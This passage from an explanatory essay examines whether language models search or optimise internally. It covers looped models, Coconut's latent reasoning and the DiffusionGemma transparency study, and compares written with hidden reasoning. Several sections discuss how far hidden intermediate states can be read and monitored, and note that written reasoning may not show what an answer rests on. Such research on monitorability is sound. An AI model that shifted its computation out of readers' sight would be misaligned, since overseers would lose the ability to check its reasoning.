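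An optimiser would settle like this, but so would much simpler processes. For example, a loop that halves its state and adds 3 moves from 0 to 3, 4.5 and 5.25 as it approaches 6. Gradient descent produced exactly these predictions in the toy regression case, but this loop has no examples and fits nothing. If the examples change to 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, the regression loop approaches 9 instead, while the simple loop still approaches 6. Researchers can't distinguish the two by watching a state settle, so they would have to change the supposed objective and check whether the state settles somewhere else. Huang and colleagues interpret such loops as taking gradient steps, but that interpretation doesn't provide this test.

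When researchers ended Huginn's loop once its predictions had almost stopped changing, the model took 3.5 more rounds per word on questions about moral scenarios than on high school mathematics. The number of rounds seems to reflect how uncertain the model is at least as much as how many logical steps a question requires.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether Ouro revises its answers by asking it whether pairs of questions from Quora meant the same thing. Probes on the activations from one round could not reliably predict the answer after the next round. Of 1,000 answers, only 551 were the same after the second and third rounds, and 361 after the second and fourth. From the fourth round onwards, the answers hardly changed.

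The researchers take this as a sign that the rounds contribute to the answer and don't merely confirm an early decision. But the question has only two possible answers, so two independent coin tosses would agree about half the time. At 36% agreement, most of the model's answers changed between the two rounds, which could happen if its answers tended to be "same" in the second round and "different" in the fourth. Such a shift would change many answers without any reconsideration of individual pairs.

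*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested whether Huginn's hidden states contain a sequence of intermediate results like those a person would write down. It gave the model arithmetic problems, told it not to write out its reasoning, and decoded the state after each round as if it were the final one. It found little evidence of a structured hidden chain of thought. On GSM8K, Huginn was less accurate with extra rounds and no written reasoning than it was with written reasoning. The paper doesn't rule out hidden reasoning in a form its methods can't decode, and it suggests activation patching as a next step. Even so, its result weighs against describing Huginn's rounds as unwritten versions of the steps in a written chain of thought.

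### Several candidates in one state

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to claiming hidden search. Its model, Coconut, feeds its last activations back in as the next input instead of writing a word and reading it back. Coconut first learns from written reasoning, and training then replaces the written steps with hidden ones in stages.

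A written step commits the model to one continuation, but a hidden state can represent several. Suppose a path from R can continue to A or X. A hidden step could store a blend of both nodes, and the next could replace it with a blend of all their neighbours. This would be breadth-first search, like the spreading marks in the maze example, except that a single list of numbers would hold all the marks. Hao and colleagues report that Coconut does this and that it beats written reasoning on some logic problems that need a lot of search.

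A search would extend each candidate and drop those that fail. A blend of candidates is not enough to show this, because a model that is unsure which of two steps comes next would also represent both. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) also found a flaw in Coconut's original training. When the model received fewer hidden steps than usual, it answered immediately instead of writing out the remaining steps. After the researchers changed how training mixes examples from different stages, the model wrote the missing steps correctly, and its accuracy with all the reasoning hidden rose substantially. Apparently, the original hidden steps had not always carried the intermediate results they were supposed to.

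The same paper describes a sensible way to test the search claim. The model does the first part of its reasoning in hidden steps and the rest in words, and the researchers observe how the range of written continuations changes as the hidden part gets longer. If the model is searching, the continuations should first spread over the branches and then concentrate on those that lead to the goal. A stronger test would be to remove one branch from the hidden state and check that only its continuations disappear.

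### Revising a whole draft

A text diffusion model starts with a draft of random words and repeatedly revises all of it. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) examined such a model from their own organisation, Google DeepMind. DiffusionGemma is an adapted Gemma 4 model that revises each draft up to 48 times, though it usually stops after 12 to 16. Each revision passes to the next the current words and, for every position, a blend of possible words weighted by their probabilities.

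How much of the computation is hidden depends on whether people can read the blends. If they can't, the model's opaque serial depth (the longest chain of computation between readable points) is at most 608,016, or 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding ordinary Gemma model. If they can, it falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma figure.

To decide which figure fits better, Engels and colleagues removed information from the blends. DiffusionGemma did as well on tests of coding, mathematics and science when the blends kept only words with a probability above 3%, or only the eight most likely words. Under the 3% rule, more than 85% of the remaining words, even in the earliest revisions, matched or resembled words at the same or a nearby position in the final text. The blends therefore consist mostly of guesses about the answer. But a blend of words is still a "soft" token, and Sheffield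 and colleagues count soft tokens as opaque, so the larger figure would presumably apply under their stricter rule.

Readable intermediate states can still be hard to follow. When the researchers asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to answer before explaining, its draft first gave 9, which would be right if 400 itself counted. Once it had filled in the explanation, it changed the answer to 8. An ordinary language model can't revise a word it has already written, and DiffusionGemma sometimes can't either, because a confident early guess can become fixed before the explanation is complete.

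A few revisions earlier, the same draft had contained two overlapping versions, one with room for a one-digit answer and one for a two-digit answer. The versions differed mainly in spacing. Engels and colleagues compare this to beam search, which keeps several partial solutions and extends the best ones, but they did not find the model storing several different ideas this way.

In another task, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes succeeded by writing the 3, using it to calculate the next terms and then replacing it. The model needed the 3 to get the result, but the digit is visible only in the intermediate drafts, not in the answer.

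In practice, DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as the ordinary Gemma model. Other models that read the reasoning and answers of each could infer about equally well what had influenced them. This may be partly because DiffusionGemma needs several drafts for a long answer and writes them one after another, as an ordinary model writes words.

### Trying, checking and backtracking in words

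The clearest examples of language models searching are in their written reasoning. In January 2025, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it trained by reinforcement learning to reach correct final answers, without showing it examples of good reasoning. During training, its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, its reasoning grew much longer, and it increasingly rechecked its steps and tried other approaches. The reward did not directly depend on these habits, so training reinforced them because they led to more correct answers.

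Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning creates such habits. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) used it to train two small models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A Qwen model, which checked its work and backtracked before this training, improved far more than a Llama model, which rarely did. The gap largely closed after the researchers showed the Llama model examples of these habits, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. A model had to be able to use the habits before reward could strengthen them.

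Yue and colleagues (2025) argued more broadly that reinforcement learning amplifies abilities the base model already has. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up or did better when each had hundreds. A base model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts, for example, has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Training that raised its success rate to 60% would make it far more useful, but only at something it could already do.

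Critics reply that a base model with hundreds of attempts can reach a short numerical answer through faulty reasoning, which inflates its score. Researchers at Nvidia also reported that models given longer reinforcement learning solved some tasks that the base model failed at every attempt. The evidence favours amplification for short training runs and is less settled for long ones. Even amplification matters for the link between extra steps and optimisation, because it means that when a model has room to write, reward leads it to use more of that room for search. To show that the room itself is the cause, researchers would have to give the same training to a model that must answer immediately.

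So far, there is no comparable result for hidden loops. Zhu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on Ouro in two ways and found no significant improvement over the model they started with. They attribute one failure to software that can't handle a varying number of rounds, and the other to the limited room for improvement in small models that were already extensively trained. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether a hidden loop could learn to search through reinforcement learning.

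### Does written search count as internal?

A chain of thought gives a model both state and repeated computation, and a memory file lets the state last longer. An AI agent that saves notes about a failed approach and reads them the next day can continue its search after everything else in its context is gone. This is close to the network Hubinger and colleagues imagined in 2019, which keeps its state from one episode to the next, except that the agent's state is text.

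Such a search is internal if the model is taken to be the whole system that turns a question into an answer. If the model is only the network in a single pass, the search happens outside it, and the network just proposes and judges individual steps. The first definition fits the 2019 concern better, because training shapes both the candidates the system considers and how it chooses among them. But the concern was partly about optimisation that nobody can see, and people can read at least some of these candidates.

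People who read a model's written reasoning may not be able to tell what its choice was really based on. On the Quora questions, Zhu and colleagues found that a simple probe could predict the eventual answer of an ordinary reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, almost perfectly. They conclude that the written reasoning hardly affected the result. But judging whether two short questions mean the same thing probably takes only one pass, so the model had little need for written steps. On problems too long for a single pass, the model has to use the text for some of the computation.

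### What frontier models are known to use

No developer appears to have confirmed in its own documents that a deployed frontier model carries its reasoning forward in a hidden loop. Engels and colleagues write that most current frontier systems reason in natural language, and treat a shift to latent reasoning as an open question. The released model DiffusionGemma passes more than plain text between steps, but it is not a frontier model. The claim by OpenAI's chief scientist about GPT-6 Astra's depth, mentioned earlier, would be hard to reconcile with a long hidden loop, but it does not describe the architecture.

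Turning activations into a single word discards most of the information in them, which gives developers a reason to pass the activations on directly. But models already reason well in language after learning from human text, so hidden reasoning might need a great deal of training before it outperformed written reasoning. Engels and colleagues warn that their findings on readability depend on how DiffusionGemma works, and that extensive reinforcement learning could make a similar model's intermediate states much harder to read.

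Ordinary transformers are doing more without writing out intermediate steps. According to work that Engels and colleagues cite, recent frontier models increasingly combine several facts in a single pass and can handle longer tasks without a chain of thought. Some also do better at mathematics when the prompt includes filler tokens, which carry no information but give the network more positions at which to compute. These positions allow more parallel computation without adding sequential steps, so a model can do more hidden computation even if its architecture has no loop.
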